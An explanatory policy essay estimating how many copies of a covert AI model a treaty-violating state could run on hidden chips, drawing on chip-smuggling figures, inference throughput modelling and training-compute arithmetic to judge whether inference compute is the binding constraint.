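# Inference compute as a limit on what a state can do with a covert AI model

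## What does it mean to exploit a covert AI model, and how many chips could be hidden?

A covert AI model is one that a state holds or uses secretly, in breach of an international agreement it has signed. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have sketched one, and the idea has supporters in the industry. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anyone who proposes such an agreement has to explain how its members would catch cheating, and the obvious fear is that a government trains a forbidden model in secret. But a trained model is only a stored file, and to exploit it a state has to run it on enough chips, for long enough, to achieve something outside the data center, such as finding a weapon design, breaking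 into foreign networks, or speeding up its own research. These uses take very different amounts of computing, and a state that has to hide its chips will not have many.

### Models, tokens and chips

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer's computers have the model predict text or attempt tasks, and adjust the weights after each try. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to make it. Inference means running the finished model, which takes in and produces text as tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Every token requires some arithmetic, so inference requires more computation for as long as anyone uses the model.

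A state with few chips can, up to a point, compensate by training a model for longer, because training depends on the total compute used. But inference is limited by how many tokens the chips can produce each day, so waiting does not help a state that needs ten times as many this week.

A running copy is one instance of the model working on one stream of text. A single set of weights loaded onto a group of chips can serve many copies at once, so extra copies need hardly any storage, but each uses some of the chips' capacity. Copies run at different speeds, so the unit used here is the standard agent, a copy that writes 35 tokens a second without pause, or about 3 million tokens a day.

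Chips are also usually counted in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, a data-center chip released in 2022. The research group Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit fits training better than inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an earlier scenario about superhuman AI, also defines H100e by processing performance, but it uses memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory) to estimate how many research agents a company could run. Two fleets with the same H100e can therefore support different numbers of copies of a model.

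In economics, a binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so more of any other input would not help. A bakery whose only oven bakes 200 loaves a day gains nothing from a second delivery of flour. If the owner buys three more ovens, flour or the number of customers may become the constraint. For a state with a covert model, the binding constraint could be the model, the chips to run it, or something outside computing, such as laboratories or factories. If it is inference compute, more hidden chips help a lot and a second stolen model of the same quality adds nothing. Extra chips sit idle if the constraint is laboratory space.

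### Ways to come by a forbidden model

A state could secretly train a model on undeclared chips. It could steal one by copying the weights from the servers of a company or another government. It could adapt a model that the agreement permits, for instance by training it further on a forbidden subject or removing its refusals. Or it could ask a stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

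Secretly training a model from scratch is the expensive route. The other routes, such as distillation and weight theft, let a state draw on computing that someone else has already paid for. In *Plan A*, a list of open research problems, Larsen (2026) asks for better ways to bound how much capability a copier can gain through distillation, and whether governments could tell early on if weight theft is preventable. An agreement that policed only large training runs would miss weight theft. But a state that steals a model, like one that trains its own, still needs chips to run it.

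### Why inspectors would count chips

Model weights fit on a few disks and people can carry algorithms in their heads, but chips are bulky, expensive and use a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) argues that compute is a better point of intervention than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it and inspectors can count it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier developers cannot do without compute, since the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

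The supply chain also helps, because only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay whose author wrote small parts of the plan it describes, explains how the United States and China might use these facts. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips by placing auditors in the factories and allowing shipments only to licensed customers. They then locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers that draw as much power as a whole power plant produces, and the governments trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Finally, they move nearly all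 the chips into declared data centers, where each side can inspect the other's machines and install monitoring equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, concludes that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Inspectors under such a scheme must check that declared chips do only what their owners report and that no large stock of undeclared chips exists. The second check limits how much unmonitored compute a cheat has. Proposals mostly approach it by tracking chips from the factory onward, because a hidden building may be hard to spot and because developers are learning to link scattered sites so that they work as one.

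A state could hardly use ordinary phones and computers in secret, at least to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one would require linking 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

### How many chips could escape the count

In *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, Larsen and five co-authors describe a scenario in which the US and China strike a deal in 2029. They recommend this course but do not expect events to follow it. In a supplement on covert projects, they estimate with 80% confidence that a Chinese diversion effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute.

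That range assumes that China diverts the chips competently, starting a year before the deal while chips still move freely, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It refers to the hidden stock when the deal begins. The diversion counts as successful if the United States has no unambiguous evidence of a violation, even if American officials strongly suspect one. The range would be higher if inspectors were less competent or China started earlier.

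In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range comes to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median estimate of what China could divert, before any allowance for detection, is 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the total. In the branch of the scenario where a covert project goes ahead, the project has only about 500,000, and the authors think inspectors would very probably discover even a project of that size. But 500,000 is not a worst case, because the median estimate of what could be diverted is three times as high.

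The percentages are also easy to misread because they measure shares of different totals. The AI Futures Project's range is a share of the world's compute, while Astral Codex Ten says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in audited sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's access at about an eighth of the world total, including computing that Chinese firms rent through the cloud. If that proportion held, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 11% of China's. An American inspector might then have to accept that one Chinese chip in nine was missing, which would be harder to justify to a legislature than 1.5%.

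Larsen writes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. No one has ever run an inspection regime for AI chips, so the estimated range can't be checked against past results. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that states could declare, but that figure describes where chips are now, before any government has had a reason to move them.

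### Smuggled chips and hidden chips

Smuggling chips into China is a related kind of evasion. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median is about 3% of the world's stock at that date and roughly a third of China's.

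Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, its researchers collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Most of these come from two cases, with about 141,000 H100e in the case against employees of the server maker Supermicro and about 111,000 linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers then lowered the total to account for false allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. Second, they multiplied the number of gray-market vendors in China by the volume each might sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the second gave 700,000. That agreement is reassuring, but the assumed detection rate, which strongly affects the result, relies on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

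The figure of 660,000 smuggled chips probably overstates how many China could hide from inspectors. Smugglers have to deceive American exporters and officials, but selling the chips is legal once they are in China. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors offering them online, as Epoch AI recounts. One broker's $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia sent its own staff to inspect the installation. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips through multimillion-dollar contracts to Chinese institutions, most of them with ties to the government and the defense industry. If outsiders can find this much without China's cooperation, inspectors with access to Chinese sites and records should find a good deal more. China could also declare some of the smuggled chips when an agreement begins, and those would no longer be hidden.

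China could also hide chips that it imported lawfully or that Huawei made domestically. The smuggling estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the size of a covert fleet. It does show that hundreds of thousands of H100e can be smuggled past a control that a major power is trying to enforce. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, those 660,000 H100e would be about 0.3% of the world's stock by 2029, well within the range for diversion.

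### Three hidden fleets

The plausible numbers span a wide range, so three fixed cases are more useful than one best guess. The power figures in the table assume that every chip is an H100 running at full load and drawing about 1.3 kilowatts, which includes its share of the server's power but not cooling. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

| Hidden fleet | Size (H100e) | Share of 200 million H100e | Power |
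|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 | 0.000008% | 20 kilowatts |
| Medium | 10,000 | 0.005% | 13 megawatts |
| Large | 500,000 | 0.25% | 650 megawatts |

The small fleet is 16 H100e, or two ordinary eight-chip servers, which fit in a closet. One draft treaty would require registration only above that size. The smallest case in Epoch AI's list of chip smuggling involves a student with six chips. No realistic inspectorate could rule out a fleet this small, so we can presume that any state that wants one has it.

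A single smuggling operation can deliver about 10,000 H100e. One case on the same list, involving a company called Aperia, concerns roughly 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. Many governments besides China's could obtain that many chips. The number is only a twentieth of the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, so a medium fleet would be a poor result for a competent Chinese effort.

The large fleet has 500,000 H100e, the figure used in the AI Futures Project's covert branch. That is close to the median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025. Only a national program could assemble and conceal a fleet this size. If built from older chips, it would use as much electricity as a mid-sized power station generates, so its operators would have to spread it over many sites or disguise it as some other heavy industry.

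## How many copies of a model can a given number of chips run?

The number of standard agents a fleet can run equals the number of tokens its chips generate each second, divided by 35. The token rate is hard to estimate because one modern chip may generate a few hundred tokens a second or several thousand, depending on the size of the model, the length of the prompts and how many users share the chip.

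### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens in the prompt in parallel. The prompt is everything the model has to take into account, such as instructions, documents, code and the conversation so far. In the second stage, called decode, the chips generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

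Both stages use the model's weights, also known as parameters. Each parameter that takes part contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

The word "active" is needed because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token. Each token therefore takes about 64 billion operations.

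The model also has to relate each token to the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. This adds

attention operations per token = 2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers.

Context length is the number of earlier tokens the model uses. Layers are the successive stages a token passes through, and each layer has several heads, which compare tokens in parallel. For every earlier token, a head uses a list of dₖ numbers (the key) to calculate how relevant that token is and a list of dᵥ numbers (the value) to draw information from it. For a given model, only the context length in the formula varies. Each token in a prompt is compared with all the earlier ones, so the attention computation for the whole prompt grows with the square of its length, and a prompt 16 times as long needs 256 times as much.

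The chips keep the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Kimi K2.6 compresses this cache to about 35 kilobytes per token, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes up 280 megabytes. Each running copy needs its own cache.

A chip must also fetch the weights and the cache from memory before it can compute with them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which models the process in detail, takes the time for each stage to be that of the slower job:

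time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

This is a fair approximation, because one job usually takes much longer than the other, and when their times are close the chip can often do both at once. In prefill the slow job is arithmetic, since one fetch of the weights serves thousands of prompt tokens. In decode the limit is memory bandwidth, because the chips have to fetch the weights again for every token they add to an answer and do little arithmetic each time.

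### Why it pays to serve many users at once

Suppose Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which work together as one machine and can fetch 576 terabytes a second. At half a byte per parameter, the weights come to 500 gigabytes, and fetching them takes 0.87 milliseconds. With 100 users on the rack, one fetch yields 100 tokens, one for each of them. With 800 users it yields 800. (When there are very few users the chips can skip some of the experts, but that saving disappears at around a hundred.)

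Each extra user adds only the time it takes to read one more KV cache. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI puts the memory time for a batch of B users at

869 + 0.5B milliseconds.

100 users get their answers in about 0.92 seconds and 800 users get theirs in 1.27 seconds, so eight times the output takes only 38% longer.

The arithmetic time, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of users, B. Each user adds about 1 millisecond for prefill and 0.5 for decode, or 1.5B milliseconds in all. A technique called chunked prefill lets the chips process the next batch of prompts while they wait for data from memory, so the total time is the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B. The two are equal at about 870 users, where the rack reaches a ceiling of about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding more users slows the service for everyone without raising total output. Epoch AI also gives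 the decode figure as 0.3 milliseconds, which would raise the ceiling by about 15%. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches its ceiling at 130 users, because longer prompts add arithmetic faster than they add data to move.

Benchmarks show the same trade-off between total output and speed for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the industry group MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. With five requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests at once, it generated 48,929, or 32 per user. Total output rose 61-fold, while each user's speed fell to a fifth. The slowest tenth of requests also waited more than nine seconds for the first token, up from a fifth of a second. A chatbot company would lose customers over such delays,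 but a covert program whose agents work for days could tolerate them. A hidden fleet can therefore run its chips at the heavy, efficient loads that many commercial services have to avoid.

Operators also commonly use speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so each fetch of the weights can yield more than one token per user. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size. It does not speed up prefill, and total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

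### An estimate for one rack

Epoch AI applied this model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, assuming that every chip was in a 72-chip rack and ran Kimi K2.6. The GB300 is a later version with more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. The researchers stored the weights in 4 bits and the cache in 8 bits, and fixed the answers at 1,000 tokens. They required at least 35 tokens a second for each user, which they judged to be about the slowest speed that feels acceptable. The standard agent runs at this minimum speed.

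They tried three prompt lengths. The shortest, 8,000 tokens, is slightly longer than the average query on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The middle one, 25,000, is typical of requests from coding agents. The longest, 128,000, represents long coding sessions, which can reach several hundred thousand tokens.

If its chips ran at their specified speeds, a GB200 rack handling short prompts would write between 610,000 and 640,000 tokens a second (Epoch AI gives both figures). Real chips are slower, so Epoch AI compared its performance model's predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. The predictions fit best with the chips at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lowered the estimate for short prompts to about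 400,000 tokens a second per rack. The drop is close to what the 65% figure alone would produce, as expected when arithmetic speed is the limit.

The figure of 400,000 is still an extrapolation. Before calibration, the model overestimated the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in runs with high output, but even the largest of those runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

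Measurements of a different model give more reason for caution. *AI Inference Overview*, by SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that runs the benchmarks, lists about 250 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro on short requests, using Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. A rate of 400,000 tokens a second per rack is about 5,600 per chip, or 22 times as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.5 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6, and eight-chip servers, the usual form for these chips, get roughly half as much out of each chip as a rack does. Those two differences explain a factor of about three, and the remaining factor of seven has to come from the faster service in the test (75 tokens a second for each user), from software, or from optimism in the estimate. It would be safer to treat 400,000 as a rate a skilled operator might reach than as a typical rate.

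Epoch AI estimated that the world's 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks could together generate 20 billion output tokens a second with short prompts, 6 billion with medium ones and 500 million with long ones. The long prompts are 16 times the length of the short ones but reduce output by a factor of 40, mainly because attention work grows quadratically with prompt length.

### From racks to hidden fleets

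Dividing 20 billion tokens a second by 48,000 racks gives about 417,000 per rack, and dividing that by 35 gives roughly 12,000 standard agents per rack. The same steps give 3,600 with medium prompts and 300 with long ones.

A rack of 72 GB300 chips counts as 180 H100-equivalents (H100e), because Nexithon Technologies gives each chip 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. A GB200 rack also counts as about 180, since it performs 360 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵. As a check, 48,000 racks at 180 each make 8.6 million H100e. Epoch AI says these racks held roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported a total of more than 15 million in January, which is consistent with this figure. So is the earlier estimate that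 660,000 smuggled H100e were about 3% of the world's stock.

The table applies these rates to the three hidden fleets. It assumes new chips in full racks, busy all the time, running a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

| Fleet | Racks | Agents, short prompts (8,000 tokens) | Agents, medium prompts (25,000) | Agents, long prompts (128,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack (180 H100e) | 1 | 12,000 | 3,600 | 300 |
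| Small (16 H100e) | 0.09 | 1,100 | 320 | 26 |
| Medium (10,000 H100e) | 56 | 660,000 | 200,000 | 17,000 |
| Large (500,000 H100e) | 2,800 | 33 million | 10 million | 830,000 |

Under the table's assumptions, even two servers' worth of computing power can run hundreds of copies of a trillion-parameter model, each writing 3 million tokens a day, about three times what Epoch AI infers for the average Meta employee.

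A standard agent is a stream of text, though, and may do more or less than one person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated how many human workers a company's computing power could match on tasks that AI could already do. The central estimate for a company with OpenAI's hardware was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The table does not convert agents into workers because the conversion depends heavily on the task.

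### Agents that reuse their context

The long-prompt column is probably too low for most agents. Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange in which the chips read the whole prompt from scratch. But an agent repeatedly issues a command, receives the result, and sends the model its entire history again with a little added at the end. If the chips still hold the KV cache from the previous turn, they only have to read the addition.

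To measure how much this helps, SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* reports that the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or about 300 times as much input as output. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed the sessions on various chips. One server with eight B300s handled 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at once, with about 92% of the context already in its caches.

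With that much reuse, little prefill remains, and the chips spend most of their time reading the cache. A Kimi K2.6 cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips read all of it at each step. At 30% of peak bandwidth, a GB200 rack could do this some 39,000 times a second, enough for 1,100 standard agents. Speculative decoding would allow up to about 2,900, at which point the caches would fill the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory. By this rough calculation, which ignores the remaining prefill, a rack could run between 1,000 and 3,000 agents with long but mostly unchanged contexts. That is much closer to the medium column than to the long one, so the medium column is the best single guide to how many agents a fleet can run.

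The benchmark ran 384 sessions on eight chips, the same density as 3,500 on a rack, but these sessions are easier to support than standard agents, which never stop writing. A session in this test includes the time an agent spends waiting for its tools, for example while a program compiles, and the chips can serve other sessions in the meantime. The result therefore does not show that a rack could run 3,500 standard agents.

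### Older chips and larger models

A state that has hoarded chips for years, or bought whatever smugglers could get, will own many older ones. Counting chips in H100e understates how much worse these are than newer chips at running agents, because it compares arithmetic speed, while memory and the links between chips have improved faster. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that also accounts for memory and these links. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, a GB300 has about 25 times an H100's capacity for running agents, though only 2.5 times its arithmetic speed.

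So 10,000 actual H100s would run perhaps a tenth as many agents as the table shows, or 20,000 with medium prompts instead of 200,000. The reduction should be smaller for short requests, where arithmetic matters more. Quilici and colleagues observed the memory problem on the H200, an H100 with more memory. It served DeepSeek V4 Pro competitively with few sessions, but fell behind newer chips as sessions increased because it ran out of memory. An inspector who knows only that 10,000 H100e are missing cannot tell which of these fleets the state has.

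The secret model may also be much larger than Kimi K2.6, since a state that risks breaking an agreement presumably wants a better model than those anyone can download. Kimi K2.6 was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in May 2026, but it scored only 152, about level with GPT-5 from the previous August. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record score had reached 174 by November.

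Where arithmetic is the limit, a model with twice as many active parameters produces roughly half as many tokens. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so the number of copies has to be estimated another way. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many agents could run on all the AI chips that manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. They projected about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Using the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That is roughly 33 million to 170 million agents, because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, a little over four times a full-time job. On these figures, the same hardware could run 11 to 57 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro as of a top model. The range is wide because developers keep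 the details of the top models secret. For a state that had stolen one of these models, dividing the table's figures by ten would be a mild assumption.

### When there are too few chips to load the model

The table also overstates what the small fleet can run, because it assumes the efficiency of a full rack, and 16 H100e is less than a tenth of a rack. Small groups of chips serve fewer users at once, so they produce fewer tokens each time they fetch the weights. In the same index, a chip in a 72-chip rack has 1.9 times the capacity of a nearly identical chip in a group of eight. Newer chips in an ordinary server would therefore run about 170 agents with medium prompts, rather than 320. Sixteen actual H100s would run closer to 30. That figure includes the tenfold penalty for older chips, which probably already accounts for the smaller groups.

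A state also needs a minimum number of chips to run even one copy at a useful speed, because their fast memory has to hold the entire model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so seven can hold the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6, and a closet with 16 has plenty of room left for caches. Kimi K3, Moonshot's later model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each. Sixteen H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes, so the state would have to compress the model further or keep part of it in the servers' ordinary memory, which is far slower.

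Quilici and colleagues, who think Kimi K3 is about as large as Anthropic's top models, could not fit it on a single eight-chip B200 server. They report that it runs poorly on chips of the H100's generation and responds quickly only with software that spreads it over 32 chips. So the smallest hidden fleet, which no inspectorate could rule out, may be unable to run the largest models at all if its chips are older.

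The same minimum applies to each site of a bigger fleet. Copies of a model do not need to communicate with each other, so a state can split 10,000 chips among many buildings with little loss, as long as each building holds a few racks. If it hid them in groups of 16 at separate sites, each site would have the same problem as the small fleet.

### Idle chips and combined errors

The table assumes that every chip is busy around the clock. Chips that are idle half the time produce half as many tokens. Machines break down, and a covert program may run out of useful tasks for its agents at night or between projects. Unlike a cloud company, it can't fill those gaps with other customers' work.

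The estimate is also based on the chips and software of early 2026. Such figures go out of date quickly, as Li shows in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

Several of these errors could occur together. In the table, the medium fleet runs 200,000 agents with medium prompts. Replacing the new chips with H100s reduces that to 20,000. A model ten times as demanding cuts it to 2,000, and idling half the time leaves the equivalent of 1,000 agents working without pause. Under the same assumptions, the large fleet runs the equivalent of about 50,000 agents, and the small fleet runs one or two if the model fits in its memory and none otherwise. The true numbers could be lower still, because running a very large model on chips with little memory probably reduces the number of agents by more than the two separate reductions imply.

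## If a state can train a model, does it already have the chips to run it?

The counts above take the size of the hidden fleet as given. But a state that trained its model in secret can also run it on the chips it used for training. Several writers have argued that any group of chips able to train a powerful model can run a vast number of copies of it. If they are right, inference compute would hardly limit a cheating state that had trained its own model.

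### Spending the training budget twice

Holden Karnofsky made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can do from a computer. He wrote that whoever created it could use the same computing power it took to create it to "run several hundred million copies for about a year each". He based his figures on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such a system would need. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same amount of computing as training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

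Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it". He says this number matches projected computing cluster sizes for about 2027, and he expects each instance to work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Karnofsky's number comes from spending the whole training budget again over a year. Amodei's is the number of copies that could run at once on the training machines. Amodei's measure is more useful for a state with a fixed stock of hidden chips, and it depends on how long the training took.

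### What the budget buys

Call the number of active parameters N and the number of tokens in the training text D. During training, the model predicts each token, which takes about 2N operations, just as in inference. Working out how to change each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or 4N. So

training operations ≈ 6ND.

The finished model needs about 2N operations per token, which means that

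tokens from the same budget ≈ 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D.

N cancels out. Whatever the model's size, the operations that trained it would let it process three times as much text as it was trained on. If the training lasted T seconds, and the chips work as efficiently afterwards, they process 3D ÷ T tokens a second. A standard agent writes 35 tokens a second, so

number of agents ≈ 3D ÷ (35 × T).

Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. With the same amount of compute, the trained model could process 120 trillion tokens. A standard agent writes about 1.1 billion tokens a year, so this is enough to run 109,000 agents for a year. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 400,000 agents at once.

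Karnofsky's total was nearly 3,000 times as high. The system he imagined needs 10,000 times as many operations to train, but only about four times as many per second to run. He therefore gets hundreds of millions of copies because he assumes an enormous training run, and a state that trains a model with far less computing can't expect nearly as many.

Even 400,000 agents is too high, because the 120 trillion tokens include those the model reads. With prompts of 25,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the model reads 25 tokens for every one it writes, which leaves about 15,000 agents. The reduction would be smaller for agents that reuse their context.

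The number of chips needed depends on what share of their top speed they reach. An H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers reach 15 to 35% of top speed when they train a model to predict text on a version of the H100 sold in China. At 35%, the 100-day run needs about 32,000 H100s.

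A medium fleet of 10,000 H100s would finish the same run in about 320 days, or a little over two years at 15% of top speed. A large fleet could in principle do it in a week. The small fleet, with 16 chips, would need about 550 years.

The state that trains for 320 days gets the same model as the one that trains for 100, but it has less than a third as many chips, so it can run less than a third as many copies. By the earlier estimate for H100s and a model ten times as demanding as Kimi K2.6, the slower state's 10,000 chips would run about 2,000 agents. A state that wants to keep its training secret has a reason to train slowly, because a small fleet is easier to hide, but it can then run fewer copies.

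### When good answers take long computation

The formula also assumes that a copy needs no more computation per task than before. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, questioned this in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) and in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025). At the time, developers were reporting modest gains from training on more text, and OpenAI's o1 had shown that letting a model reason for longer before it answers could also improve results.

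Ord considers what would happen if most progress came from this inference scaling. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This is equivalent to running a hundredth as many copies, or the same number 100 times more slowly. The 2,000 agents on the medium fleet would then do the work of 20.

Ord also concludes that stolen weights would be worth less. Running the model at anything like the scale of today's leading models would cost a thief far more than the theft saved in training. The October version says more cautiously that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. He makes an exception for a thief who needs good answers to only a few questions.

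The February version gives a rule of thumb for how far long reasoning can replace training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By this rule, a state whose model had a tenth of the usual training could make up the difference by using about 27 times as much computation on each task. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute.

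Such a state would get very little work done. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might be about the size of Kimi K2.6, and 10,000 H100s could run about 20,000 copies of it. At 10,000 times the usual computation per task, those chips would do the work of two ordinary agents. Many inference-scaling methods also stop improving results before computation reaches that multiple. Ord notes, however, that developers were raising these limits quickly, and that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

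Ord's arithmetic is sound, but his scenario is extreme. It assumes that pre-training has stalled at about the level of GPT-4 (GPT-5 in the revision) or is advancing only slowly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, charts pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training. The loss keeps falling over time for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A state could therefore have a better model without using 100 times as much compute on each answer. Ord's division still applies to tasks that depend on long reasoning.

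### Frontier models that took under 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated this. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The model in the worked example, at 9.6 × 10²⁵, is just under 10²⁶. A fleet of 10,000 H100s, which a single smuggling operation can supply, could therefore complete a training run of that size in about a year.

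Within hours, the user backslashN on the forum LessWrong called the figure very bad news for agreements that rely on tracking compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The user added that, according to a clarification on social media, the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks. The user also pointed out that *Plan A* would let everyone publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them.

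Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶. He also guesses that methods developed since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that the exceptions would soon be within a covert program's reach.

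Kaplan's figure may still understate what a state would have to spend. Developers often distill a smaller model from a larger one, and Nesov suspects that at least one recent Claude model was made partly this way. A state without the larger model would have to build it first or distill from someone else's.

If training a forbidden model takes less compute, inference is more likely to be the binding constraint, because a smaller fleet can train the model but has less capacity to run it. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training text together, so a hundredfold cut in training operations means roughly a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text. A fleet a hundredth of the size can then train the model in the same time. By the formula, that fleet can run only a tenth as many copies, because D is ten times smaller.

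### How developers divide their chips

Amodei's "millions" fits the whole fleet of a leading company much better than the chips needed for one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. With new chips and medium prompts, 1.2 million H100e could run about 24 million copies of Kimi K2.6, or 2.4 million copies of a model ten times as demanding. The same fleet could complete the worked example's training run in about three days.

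The same gap appears in costs. By Denain and Wu's method, renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

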